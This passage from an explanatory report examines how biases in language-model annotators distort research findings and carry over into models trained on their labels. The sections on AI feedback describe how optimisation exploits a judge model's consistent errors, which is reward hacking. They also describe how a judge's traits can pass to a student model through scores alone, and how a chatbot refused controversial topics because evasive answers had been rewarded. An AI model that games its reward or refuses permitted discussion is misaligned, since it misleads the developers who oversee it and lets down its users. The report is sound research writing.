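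These shifts reflect what the models had learned about each party, much as GPT-5.6 Luna filled in celebrities' occupations in Wang and Song's experiment. They don't show that the models liked the Greens, because "positive" meant favourable to immigration, and the Greens do favour it more than the Freedom Party does. Such knowledge can even help. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise or a threat, and knowing the party would often settle which. Whether the shift is an error depends on the codebook's instructions. The party's name is useful evidence if researchers want to know what the party probably meant. It is a problem if they want to know what the text says, for instance to test whether the Freedom Party's language is really harsher, because the model's labels would then partly reflect what it already associates with the party.

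Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. Asking them to answer as an average citizen, or as one who knew little about politics, seemed to strengthen it slightly. Newer models may respond better to being told to ignore the party, since a reminder did stop Luna from using what it knew about famous people's jobs. Removing party names before labelling would be safer for a study of what texts say.

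Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases, most of them about less divisive issues. This time, which party was named made no consistent difference. Naming any party made GPT-3.5 Turbo somewhat more negative and GPT-4o somewhat less negative. Party names therefore seem to matter mainly on issues where the parties are known to disagree.

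### Topics that look partisan

When labelling news, a model may treat an article's topic as a sign of its political leaning. *MEDIA BIAS DETECTOR* (Wang, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a public website on which GPT-4o labels articles from ten news publishers on a five-step scale from Democrat to Republican. The team asked GPT-4o to explain its labels and found that it linked climate change and women's healthcare with Democrats, and immigration and crime with Republicans, whatever the article argued. An article calling for more refugees could therefore get a Republican label.

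The team observed this but did not measure how often it happens. Their definition may also encourage it, because it is based on how far an article matches each party's "viewpoints, policies, or concerns", and immigration is a Republican concern. A model that labels every article on immigration as Republican may be taking "concerns" too literally and neglecting viewpoints and policies.

The team recommends comparing how publishers cover the same event, which is sensible because the topic should then affect every publisher's label in roughly the same way. Comparisons between topics are much less reliable. The team suggests that a user might find the *Wall Street Journal* leaning Republican on immigration and slightly Democratic on the environment and reproductive rights, but if the model labels by topic, it would give almost any newspaper that profile.

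The team's human checks might not catch the problem, because the reviewers judge whether GPT-4o's answers are reasonable instead of labelling the articles themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people who saw a model's suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels.

*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) tested a related shortcut, in which an article's tone towards a topic affects the political label it gets. The study used 1,265 articles that experts at AllSides, a company that rates media bias, had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles. Llama also scored the tone towards each topic from −1 to +1. Every comparison used these same scores, so only the source of the political label varied.

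Tone had no statistically reliable effect on the experts' or Llama's labels in any group of topics. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on labelled articles raised its F1 from 50% to 72%, but tone had a reliable effect on the fine-tuned model's labels in three groups of topics. A more positive tone moved its labels to the left on social issues such as abortion and immigration, and to the right on topics connected with Donald Trump's presidency. If this is right, training can make a model more accurate and also teach it a shortcut that the experts did not use.

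The evidence for that is thin. A one-point change in tone moved the average label by about 0.02 of a category. Finding an effect for one annotator and none for another doesn't prove that the two differ, because the second effect may be too uncertain to detect. A preprint version of *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about training, reporting that the models without fine-tuning exaggerated the effect of tone and that fine-tuning brought them closer to the human labels. On the partisan topics where all four sets of labels showed a reliable effect, the direction was always the same.

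### Chinese and Western models on the news

Chinese and Western models answer political questions differently, and *Geopolitical Parallax* (Yavuz, Kabir and Özkan, 2025) reports that they also score news differently. The study used 22 embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, instead of asking chatbots for labels. The researchers classed 12 of the models as Chinese and 10 as Western. For each one, they trained simple classifiers on 658 news articles that people had rated for qualities such as fluency and subjectivity. They then applied these classifiers to articles that the model Zephyr had written about Palestine, China and the United States.

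The classifiers built on Western models gave the articles about Palestine an average probability of being subjective that was 0.109 higher than the Chinese group's. The Chinese group scored the articles slightly higher on novelty (by 0.041) and descriptiveness (by 0.028). Both groups scored the same texts, so the texts cannot explain the gap in subjectivity. But the study includes no comparison on a neutral subject such as sport, so it cannot rule out that the Western group rates everything as more subjective, whether or not it concerns Palestine.

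Yavuz and colleagues also compared the Chinese group's scores for articles about the United States with the Western group's scores for articles about China. The Chinese group's average for overall quality was 0.090 lower. This comparison can't show national bias, because the two groups scored different articles and Zephyr may have written worse ones about the United States. Having both groups score both sets would have distinguished bias from a difference in article quality.

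Models from different countries can agree closely when the task is clearer. Guey and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and a Chinese model identify which side an answer took on US–China relations, and the two models agreed closely.

### How human and model leans compare

Human annotators' values also affect these labels. Giorgi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, *Annotators with Attitudes*, which found that annotators' identities and beliefs influenced how toxic they judged a text to be. They also cite earlier work in which annotators from minorities were more likely to mark posts as hateful. But a pattern found in one group of annotators may not appear in another. Vallejo Vera and Driggers mention a 2023 review by Webb Williams and colleagues, which found gender biases among American annotators but not Dutch ones.

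To describe such differences, Giorgi and colleagues use two numbers. Prevalence, which here means the share of labels on which two groups of annotators differ, shows how common disagreement is. Intensity shows how one-sided it is:

intensity = (labels where the first group sees more hate − labels where it sees less) / (all labels where the groups differ)

An intensity of +1 means that the first group always gives the more hateful label when the two differ, −1 means that it always gives the less hateful one, and 0 means that the differences balance. The same formula can compare a model with people. Per 1,000 tweets, Mistral's error rates imply about 344 false alarms and 22 misses on hate speech. The model and human labels would differ on about 37% of the tweets, with an intensity of (344 − 22) / 366, or 0.88. Neither number depends on which side is correct, so an intensity of 0.88 could mean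 that Mistral wrongly labels tweets as hateful or that the human labellers had a narrower idea of hatred.

The formula does not separate values from other causes. The experiment in which Giorgi and colleagues had small open models pose as the annotators is also of limited help. It gives a reason not to replace a varied group of annotators with a set of personas, but it doesn't show which way the same models lean without a persona, which is how most researchers use them.

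The Austrian party experiment offers a more direct comparison because people and models labelled the same statements under the same instructions. The Greens' and Freedom Party's names each shifted people's and models' labels in the same direction, so the models seem to have picked up associations that people also have. In an earlier version of the study, *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), the Greens' name made models 46 percentage points more likely to give a positive label and people 22 points more likely.

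That comparison probably makes the models look more biased than they are. Both figures are statistical estimates of the effect on a typical ambiguous statement. Many statements are clear enough that a party name doesn't change the label, so the models' average shift across all 200 was only 13.9 points. The study gives no matching average for people. When the Freedom Party was named, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were also 25 to 27 points more likely than people to choose "negative", but they were more negative than people even when no party was named.

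The models reacted to party names more uniformly than people did. When GPT-4o had labelled a statement neutral without a party name, adding the Social Democrats' name changed the label to positive 18% of the time and never to negative. People's labels moved in both directions about equally. When a statement already seemed negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models called it negative almost every time, while people did so 80% of the time. Part of this contrast comes from the study design. Each person saw only one version of a statement, so the human comparison includes ordinary disagreement between coders.

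Human coders also relied on knowledge from outside the text. One statement proposed an annual assessment of how many immigrants Austria needed and what qualifications they should have. When no party was named, the models labelled it neutral and the human coders labelled it negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers suggest that the coders recognised a theme of Austrian anti-immigration politics. If so, the models' label may fit the wording better, but the coders' label may better reflect what the statement meant in Austrian politics.

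## How biased labels change research findings

Biased labels affect a study by distorting the numbers that researchers compute from them. The size of the distortion depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones are wrong.

### From error rates to estimated prevalence

An annotator marks a post as hateful in two situations. Either the post is hateful and the annotator catches it, or the post is harmless and the annotator raises a false alarm. If π is the true prevalence, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, the caught posts make up π × (1 − m) of the collection and the false alarms (1 − π) × f. Adding them gives

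estimated prevalence = π × (1 − m) + (1 − π) × f

In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Zephyr labels 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239, or 43%, of the texts as hate speech, which matches the true share. Its errors cancel only when the true share, π, equals f / (m + f), where m is the fraction of hate speech it misses and f is the fraction of other texts it wrongly labels as hate speech. For Zephyr that value is 43%, so the match was a coincidence of this collection.

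The same formula shows what would happen if prevalence changed. With Zephyr's error rates it simplifies to 0.239 + 0.445π, so a change of 10 points in the true prevalence moves the estimate by only 4.5 points. Suppose a platform tightens its rules and hate speech falls from 43% to 23%. The labels would show a fall to 34%, less than half the real improvement, and researchers who had found the first estimate to be exactly right would have little reason to doubt the second. (This assumes that the error rates stay fixed, which they may not if the remaining hateful posts are of a different kind.)

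More accurate labels can give a worse estimate. When the prompt asked Zephyr for brief reasoning, its miss rate fell from 31.6% to 20.2%, but its prevalence estimate rose to 47%. By the formula, its false alarm rate must have been about 22%, slightly lower than before. Zephyr made fewer errors of both kinds, but the misses no longer offset the false alarms.

### A false gap between two groups

Many studies compare groups, and even small labeling errors can distort those comparisons. Suppose the hate speech team compares 10,000 posts about immigration with 10,000 about sport, and 20% of each are truly hateful. The model misses 20% of the hateful posts in both groups. Its false alarm rate is 5% for sport but 15% for immigration, because the model labels some arguments for stricter border rules as hateful.

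- Sport: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 20%
- Immigration: 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 28%

The model labels 88% of the posts correctly, which many teams would accept, but its errors create an 8-point gap where none exists.

A significance test would not expose the problem. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance from one sample of posts to another, is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 10,000 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 10,000), or 0.6 points. The false gap is therefore about 13 standard errors wide, and researchers usually call anything above two statistically significant. Labelling more posts only makes this worse:

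| Posts per group | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.0 points | −3.8 to 19.8 points | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 points | 4.3 to 11.7 points | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.6 points | 6.8 to 9.2 points | 13.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 points | 7.9 to 8.1 points | 133 |

The standard error measures only the random variation in which posts were sampled, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The model's extra false alarms don't average out, because they occur at the same rate in every new batch. At 100 posts the interval still contains the true value of 0, but with more posts it narrows around 8. A team that could afford only a few hundred human labels would rarely face this problem on such a scale.

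The same error rates can also reverse a real difference. If only 10% of the immigration posts were hateful, the model would label 21.5% of them hateful (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15). Immigration posts would seem slightly more likely to be hateful than sport posts when they were actually half as likely. With 10,000 posts per group, the reversed difference would still be statistically significant.

Errors are less dangerous when they are equally common in both groups. They multiply the true gap by 1 − m − f, so with a miss rate m of 20% and a false alarm rate f of 10%, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 7. A team might overlook a small effect, but the gap doesn't change direction on average as long as the two error rates sum to less than one.

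### Accurate annotators, wrong effects

A less accurate annotator can therefore give a better answer than a more accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026) demonstrated this in *Benchmark Illusion* with simulated medical records for 10,000 patients, about half of whom received a new antibiotic. The annotator had to mark records that mentioned a bad reaction, such as a rash. The drug multiplied the odds of a reaction by about 2.7, a regression coefficient of 1.0.

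| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among patients on the new drug, 1% among the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among patients on the new drug, 30% among the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The second annotator makes the drug look much safer than it is, and the third makes it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose these error rates to illustrate this effect, so the simulation doesn't show how often real models err this way.

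They also relabelled the texts from two published studies, using eight models for each study. The first was a randomised trial of reading and writing lessons for 5,494 American first and second graders. Trained people had scored the children's essays, and by their scores, the lessons had an effect of 0.44 on essays about social studies. The effect was also positive but smaller with every model's scores, ranging from 0.19 with Olmo 3 7B to 0.35 with Gemma 3 27B.

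Noise might explain part of that shrinkage, since noisier scores reduce an effect measured in standard deviations. If noise were the only cause, the model whose scores best matched the human ones should have come closest to 0.44. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest correlation with the human scores (0.73, compared with 0.65 for Gemma), but it gave a rather modest effect and did not come closest. Some of the models probably scored the treated children's essays differently than people did.

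The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal, found that news on Russian state television tends to credit Russian officials when the economy does well and to blame outside forces when it does badly. With the original labels, a report was about 24 percentage points more likely to link officials to good news than to bad. Labels from some models reproduced this finding, but labels from Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B reversed it, making officials seem more likely to get blame than credit.

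The original finding could still be wrong and the two models right. The original labels came from crowd workers, who have done worse than models in other comparisons. Pairs of annotators also disagreed on 29% to 66% of the news items, which suggests that the instructions left a lot to the annotators' judgment. Even so, a researcher who happened to pick Gemma would have published the opposite result from one who picked GPT-OSS-120B, using the same data and analysis.

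### How often the conclusion changes

Two studies are too few to show how common this is. In the largest test so far, *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets. They used 18 models and at least five prompts per task to produce 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of machine labels, and counted the human result as correct.

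Machine labels can lead to four kinds of error. The table gives the rates for GPT-4o (the best overall), one of the smallest models, and labels the researchers assigned at random.

| Error | Human labels | Machine labels | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | No significant difference | Significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% | 8.0% |
| Type II | Significant difference | No significant difference | 31.7% | 59.1% | 93.0% |
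| Type S | Significant difference | Significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Type M | Significant difference | Same direction, different size | Size off by 40.5% on average | Size off by 77.1% on average | – |

Baumann and colleagues combined the first three error rates into one figure, about 31% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B. Random labels gave 53%, so the small model was only slightly better than guessing. The 31% is the average of GPT-4o's error rate when people found no difference (26.3%) and its error rate when they did (31.7% plus 4.3%, or 36%), so it is the chance of a wrong conclusion in a field where half the effects tested are real.

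Random labels rarely produce a false positive because they are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o's labels produced one about a quarter of the time, which suggests that its errors, like the false alarms on immigration posts, were often more common in one group than the other. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a real effect in the right direction, the estimate was within 10% of the human one only 2.7% of the time.

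The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from about 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology. More accurate labels generally led to fewer wrong conclusions, but on one task, some labels with an F1 of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

These figures probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance alone, and the usual cut-off is 0.05. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine labels 0.04, the machine result counts as an error, although the two are almost the same. The false positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses close to the cut-off, but errors were also common far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem. About half the hypotheses also split the texts by a keyword, such as whether they mention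 the economy, which may be a harsh test for models that react to particular words.

Baumann and colleagues also did not measure how often a second team of human coders would have reached different conclusions. Such a team would not have reproduced every conclusion either. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, raise a similar objection to an earlier study that compared several models with a single pool of crowd workers. They argue that a fair test would compare several models with several pools of people.

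### Later and parallel tests

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best, GPT-4o, is far behind the models on sale in late 2026. Larger models had lower error rates, but with diminishing returns. Going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) cut the Llama models' risk by almost 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5.

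In the same year, Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu asked how often new labels would change the findings of 14 published political science studies. They relabelled the texts with 15 models and reported that the results often altered the original conclusions (Yang 2025). A summary of the paper, *Yang, Wang, Zhou & Xu (2025)*, puts the share at 37%. This figure counts any change in the sign or statistical significance of an estimate, according to a companion note, *LLM Choice Changes Research Conclusions 37% of the Time*. The models' estimates also varied widely, with a standard deviation 1.9 times their mean, although that ratio can be large simply because the mean is close to zero.

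The 37% is close to Baumann and colleagues' 31%, but it measures changed conclusions, not wrong ones. Some of the original labels came from older classifiers trained on human examples, so when a language model gave a different label, it may sometimes have been right. Agreement with the original labels was low, with alphas between 0.12 and 0.41. The researchers labelled some texts themselves as a check, but Nakamura and colleagues point out that the coders first worked through 20 texts together and settled their differences, which gave them guidance the models never had.

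Newer models have not yet been tested as broadly. Nakamura and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but they measured agreement and did not check whether a study's conclusion held. In analyses of three datasets, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show that the choice of annotator can still flip the sign of a regression coefficient. They also caution against mistaking consistency for accuracy. Gemma 4, a recent model, had stable but low F1 scores in three runs on a political advertising task (0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144).

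### How much prompt wording matters

Rewording the prompt, which researchers often do to improve labels, had little effect on the average risk of a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues used a regression to find what predicted errors. Of the variation it could explain, differences between tasks accounted for 20.8%, accuracy for 7.7%, whether the prompt included examples for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%. Yang also reports that changing the prompt's format had only a small effect.

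Those percentages need some care because the regression explained only 15% of the variation in errors. It also held accuracy constant, so it would not have counted any benefit a prompt had from making labels more accurate.

Other researchers think prompts matter much more. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* reports that small changes in the prompt, the model or how a program extracts the label can shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan warn that different models or prompts can produce dramatically different estimates when there are no human labels to check against.

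Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a change of prompt, which can mean rewording a definition or replacing it with one that measures something else. In *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?*, Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling (2025) had four models judge whether YouTube comments were rational. Rewording the codebook changed the estimated share of rational comments much less than switching models did. But the models marked more comments as rational when given a prompt from a different study, which had its own instructions for judging comments.

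Labels that have a small effect on average can still have large effects on particular findings. Baumann and colleagues tested whether someone could get a chosen result by picking among the models and prompts in their study. At least one combination produced a statistically significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, and at least one reversed the difference for 68.3% of the hypotheses where human labels did show one.

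The first figure is less surprising than it sounds. Eighteen models and five prompts give 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 99%. Language models have made it cheap to try this many combinations. Hiring 90 teams of coders and reporting only the most convenient result would be far too expensive, but labelling a few thousand texts 90 times with models can cost less than paying a single team. A reader who sees only the final labels cannot tell how many other sets were produced first.

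### Errors that several models share

Researchers can guard against biased labels by repeating the analysis with a second model or by letting several models vote, but this works less well the more the models' mistakes overlap. Suppose three models each mislabel 15% of posts. If their errors are independent, two or more will be wrong on only 6% of posts, so a majority vote removes more than half of the errors. If all three mislabel the same posts, the vote is still wrong 15% of the time. In the comparison of immigration and sport, three models with the same false alarms would all produce the same false gap, so their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm it.

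Stolwijk and colleagues tested whether models share errors by repeating a study of comments on satirical and ordinary news videos. They combined four models with up to five prompts to get about 20 annotators, most of which matched the human labels on roughly 85% of 2,459 comments. The annotators tended to make errors on the same comments. All 20 were correct on about 20% of the comments, compared with the 4% (0.85²⁰) expected if errors at that rate were independent, and at least 15 were correct on only about 80%, compared with an expected 93%. The researchers also compared the data with four simulated patterns. In the one that fit best, the annotators agreed on a set of easy comments and, on the rest, agreed more with one another than with people.

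These errors changed the finding. The human labels showed no reliable link between the type of video and how rational the comments were, but labels from every combination of model and prompt showed more rational comments under satirical videos. In most cases, the result differed significantly from the human one. Choosing the annotator with the best F1 would not have helped, because annotators with higher F1 did not tend to have smaller biases and, for rationality, tended to have larger ones.

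The evidence for a bias that all models share is weaker than this suggests. Five prompts given to the same model will produce similar errors, so the 20 annotators were in effect closer to four independent ones. Stolwijk and colleagues also tested other concepts but presented rationality in detail because it showed the pattern most clearly. If some of the human labels were wrong, all the models could also have differed from them because the models were correct.

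Timoneda and Vallejo Vera give two reasons why models would fail on the same texts. Developers train them on overlapping text, which can leave them with the same blind spots, and some texts are hard enough that experts would disagree about them too. Only the first reason would make a shared political or cultural lean likely. The second fits Nakamura and colleagues' finding that models disagree most on the texts that divide people.

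Models don't share all their errors. In Yang, Wang, Zhou and Xu's reanalysis of 14 studies, agreement between pairs of models was moderate at best, with alphas from 0.16 to 0.69. On tasks where the models agreed more with one another, they also tended to agree more with the original labels, which one would not expect if a common bias were the main reason for their agreement.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore advise checking where each model errs before combining their labels. If the models err on different texts, one model's correct answers can offset another's mistakes. If they err on the same texts, pooling the labels adds nothing, and the team might as well use the best single model. The team needs human labels to tell these cases apart, because agreement between models doesn't show whether their shared answer is right.

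## Training other models on machine labels

A model trained on machine labels can learn the biases in those labels. Researchers train small classifiers this way, which cost far less to run on millions of texts than a large language model. AI companies also train chatbots on another model's judgments of which answers are better.

### Small classifiers

Horych, Mandl and colleagues (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of LLM Annotations in Dataset Labeling*, trained a classifier to find slanted wording in news sentences, such as a claim that the EU had "shockingly" secured vaccine doses. Three small open models labelled 64,712 sentences by majority vote, with up to eight human-labelled examples in each prompt. The researchers kept 48,330 sentences and used about 34,000 of them to train the classifier, which was about a hundredth the size of the largest annotator model. They trained a second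 copy on about 3,000 sentences from BABE, an expert-labelled dataset, and tested both copies on 1,000 other BABE sentences. They also edited sentences to see whether the labels changed.

| | Trained on machine labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 18.6% | 22.8% |
| Share of marked sentences that were not biased | 12.5% | 8.4% |
| F1 | 0.843 | 0.838 |
| Correlation with the human labels | 0.662 | 0.678 |
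| Label changed when one minority replaced another | 14.8% | 10.5% |
| Neutral sentence marked as biased after loaded words were added | 66.4% | 41.3% |

A classifier trained on human labels and one trained on machine labels did about equally well overall. The human-trained classifier had an advantage on BABE because its training sentences came from the same dataset. On a different dataset, BASIL, the machine-trained classifier did slightly better (a correlation of 0.205 against 0.174), though both did poorly. The machine-trained classifier also had over ten times as much training data. With only 3,000 machine-labelled sentences, its correlation on BABE fell to 0.638.

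The machine-trained classifier's extra false alarms would matter more in ordinary news. The test scores imply false alarm rates of about 15% for the machine-trained classifier and 9% for the human-trained one. Horych and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 10% of news sentences are biased. If so, and if error rates stayed the same, the machine-trained classifier would mark 21% of sentences as biased and the human-trained one 16%.

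The test with minorities comes closest to measuring a value bias, since replacing one group with another shouldn't affect whether the wording is slanted. The classifier trained on machine labels changed its label more often, but the test doesn't show which groups it treated differently. The researchers trained each classifier only once, so chance may explain some of the gap.

The machine-trained classifier also matched the human labels better than the majority vote of its annotators did (0.662 against 0.639). This can happen because many random errors cancel out in training. Training does not remove a consistent bias, so the TikTok classifiers described earlier learned their annotator model's errors about border control.

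A classifier can end up more biased than the model that labeled its training data. Suppose the annotator model marks 60% of arguments for stricter border rules as hateful, and the classifier can't distinguish these from the other 40%. "Hateful" is then the more likely label for any such argument, so a classifier that always outputs the more likely label will mark all of them as hateful.

To guard against political bias, Horych and colleagues used equal numbers of sentences from outlets in five groups from left to right, and made sure that half of the sentences in each group had the label "biased". This stops the classifier from learning that one side is biased more often, but the labels on individual sentences can still be wrong. The tests did not compare the classifier's errors on left-wing and right-wing text.

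### From preference labels to a chatbot

An early and influential example of training a chatbot on AI preference labels comes from Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make a helpful chatbot harmless without using human labels for harm. They worked in four steps:

1. The chatbot answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, then criticised and rewrote its answers according to written principles. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers.
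2. The new model wrote two answers to each request. A judge model estimated which one better fitted a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. One principle asked for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give.
3. The researchers trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons about harmlessness, together with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.
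4. The chatbot wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

If the judge consistently favours a certain kind of answer in the second step, the reward model learns to score that kind highly and the chatbot learns to write it. The reward model can also add preferences from its own pretraining, such as the leanings towards freedom or love that Christian and colleagues found.

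Crowd workers rated the resulting chatbot as less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. But the comparison was biased towards the new method, because these crowd workers were told to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the workers who supplied the earlier training labels were not. With too much training, the new chatbot became harsh towards users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

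In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert says that AI feedback has since become the default. He estimates that a human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more, and an AI label under a cent. But AI companies still use human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage. Anthropic has continued to use written principles. In January 2026, it published a new constitution for its model Claude and said that Claude uses it to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

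Many developers now also give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular request. The judge scores the answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that this makes it easier to see why an answer scored well. They also warn that when a system updates its own rubrics as the chatbot changes, the criteria can drift and errors can reinforce one another.

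### Why optimisation finds the judge's errors

A judge that agrees with people on almost every comparison can still produce a badly slanted chatbot. To see why, write its score for an answer as

judge's score = human score + error

where the error is consistent, so the same kind of answer always gets the same extra points. Suppose a chatbot drafts summaries of the debate over border policy, and 5% of its drafts favour looser rules. People score all the drafts between 5 and 7 out of 10, and score slanted and neutral ones equally on average. The judge adds 3 points to the slanted drafts.

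On randomly chosen drafts, the judge's average error is only 0.15 points. Its preference labels also look good, matching people's preferences on about 95% of random pairs. This is because only 9.5% of pairs contain one slanted and one neutral draft, and people would prefer the slanted one in about half of those.

The developer might instead generate several drafts for each question and keep the one the judge scores highest. Any slanted draft scores at least 8, so it beats every neutral one.

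| Drafts per question | Chance that the chosen draft is slanted |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

The chosen drafts may also be worse in other ways. When only one of 20 drafts is slanted, the judge picks it even if people would have ranked it last.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes high-scoring answers more common. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In this example, if training finds the best trade-off between score and penalty, then

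new odds of a slanted draft = old odds × exp(3 / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. The share of slanted drafts rises from 5% to about 13% with a β of 3, to 51% with a β of 1, and to 96% with a β of 0.5. A stronger penalty limits the slant, but it also limits how much the chatbot can improve.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue that a reward model's average error matters less than its error on the answers that optimisation selects. Training also changes which answers the chatbot writes, so it may produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in the labelled data. A reward model can do well on a test set of ordinary comparisons and still fail on these answers. Averaging several reward models' scores can help, but, like voting among annotator models, it doesn't remove shared errors.

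A judge model's bias doesn't always need to be visible in the text to pass to a model trained on its labels. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found in experiments on small models that a judge's trait could reach a student model through scores alone, although they detected no transfer in many of the settings they tested.

### Correcting AI feedback with a few human labels

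Human labels can reveal an AI judge's bias, but labelling every comparison by hand would cancel the savings. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a small set of comparisons with both human and AI labels to correct a much larger set with only AI labels. A later section applies the same idea to ordinary estimates.

Suppose a language model judge picks a new chatbot's answers over the old one's in 70% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs that both people and the judge labelled, the judge picks the new chatbot 72% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time. The judge's estimated bias is 12 points, so the corrected figure is 70 − 12, or 58%. Training can then aim to raise the corrected figure instead of the judge's uncorrected one.

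The second of the paper's two methods, DIPO, works this way, recalculating the correction as the chatbot changes. The first, DDPO, applies the correction to the training loss, a measure of how poorly the chatbot's preferences fit the labels. DDPO takes less computation because it doesn't require new answers during training. If a different model wrote the human-labelled answers, both methods give more weight to the answers that the relevant chatbot would be likely to write.

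The guarantees assume that the human labels are accurate and independent of one another, and that the human-labelled pairs cover the kinds of answers the chatbot might write. They also assume that the chatbot is flexible enough to learn what people prefer, but not so flexible that it fits noise. DDPO further assumes that the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores.

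Under these assumptions, the shortfall of a chatbot trained with DDPO, compared with the best possible one, is at most proportional to

√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν × (error in the weights)

Here N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, v the complexity of the chatbot, and ν the rate at which the judge and people disagree. Adding AI labels shrinks only the first term. If the judge disagrees with people on 40% of pairs instead of 10%, keeping the second term the same takes four times as many human labels. With DIPO, the judge's error is multiplied by the error in the weights, so a small error in one limits the effect of the other.

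In most of the tests, Xia and colleagues made artificial "AI" labels by flipping 40% of the original labels at random, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. In another test, a small model supplied the "AI" labels and a stronger model supplied the "human" ones. The table shows how often the chatbot's answer beat a comparison answer after training with DDPO, on an uncorrected mixture of labels, or on the correct labels for every pair.

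| Test | Uncorrected mixture | DDPO | All correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

DDPO closed about 90% of the gap on summaries and dialogue with randomly flipped labels, and about 60% with a small model as judge. The second test is more relevant because a real model's errors are unlikely to be purely random. Random flips only weaken the signal about which answers people prefer, while a consistent bias pushes the chatbot in a particular direction. DIPO has the stronger theoretical guarantees, but it closed less than half of the gap in every test.

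None of the tests used a judge with a known political or cultural lean. The researchers also did not report results for a chatbot trained only on the pairs with correct labels, so it is unclear how much the AI labels added.

Like any check on a small sample, the correction can miss a bias on a rare topic. A developer who suspects one would have to collect human labels on that topic specifically. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so it would train the chatbot towards any values those labellers shared.

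### The case for written principles

Replacing human labellers with an AI judge may make a chatbot's values easier to inspect, because the judge can follow a written list of principles that anyone can read and criticise. Bai and colleagues, who used 16 principles, argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles for a chatbot, even if they leave them unstated. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of labels, which are often private, and nobody can read them all and summarise their combined effect.

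Human labels can hide a preference. Anthropic's earlier chatbot often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowd workers had rewarded evasive answers, which the company had not wanted. To change this with human feedback, a developer would have to write new instructions and pay people to label new comparisons, whereas a developer using an AI judge can edit a principle and rerun the labelling. When Bai and colleagues reworded their principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, their chatbot's answers seemed to improve, though the researchers did not measure the effect.

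An AI judge may also be more consistent than a changing group of workers. Lambert cites a rule of thumb that human preference data is noisier but less biased than AI data. Human data can still be biased, as the crowd workers' preference for evasive answers showed. But if the rule is broadly right, consistency helps only when the judge applies the principles as intended.

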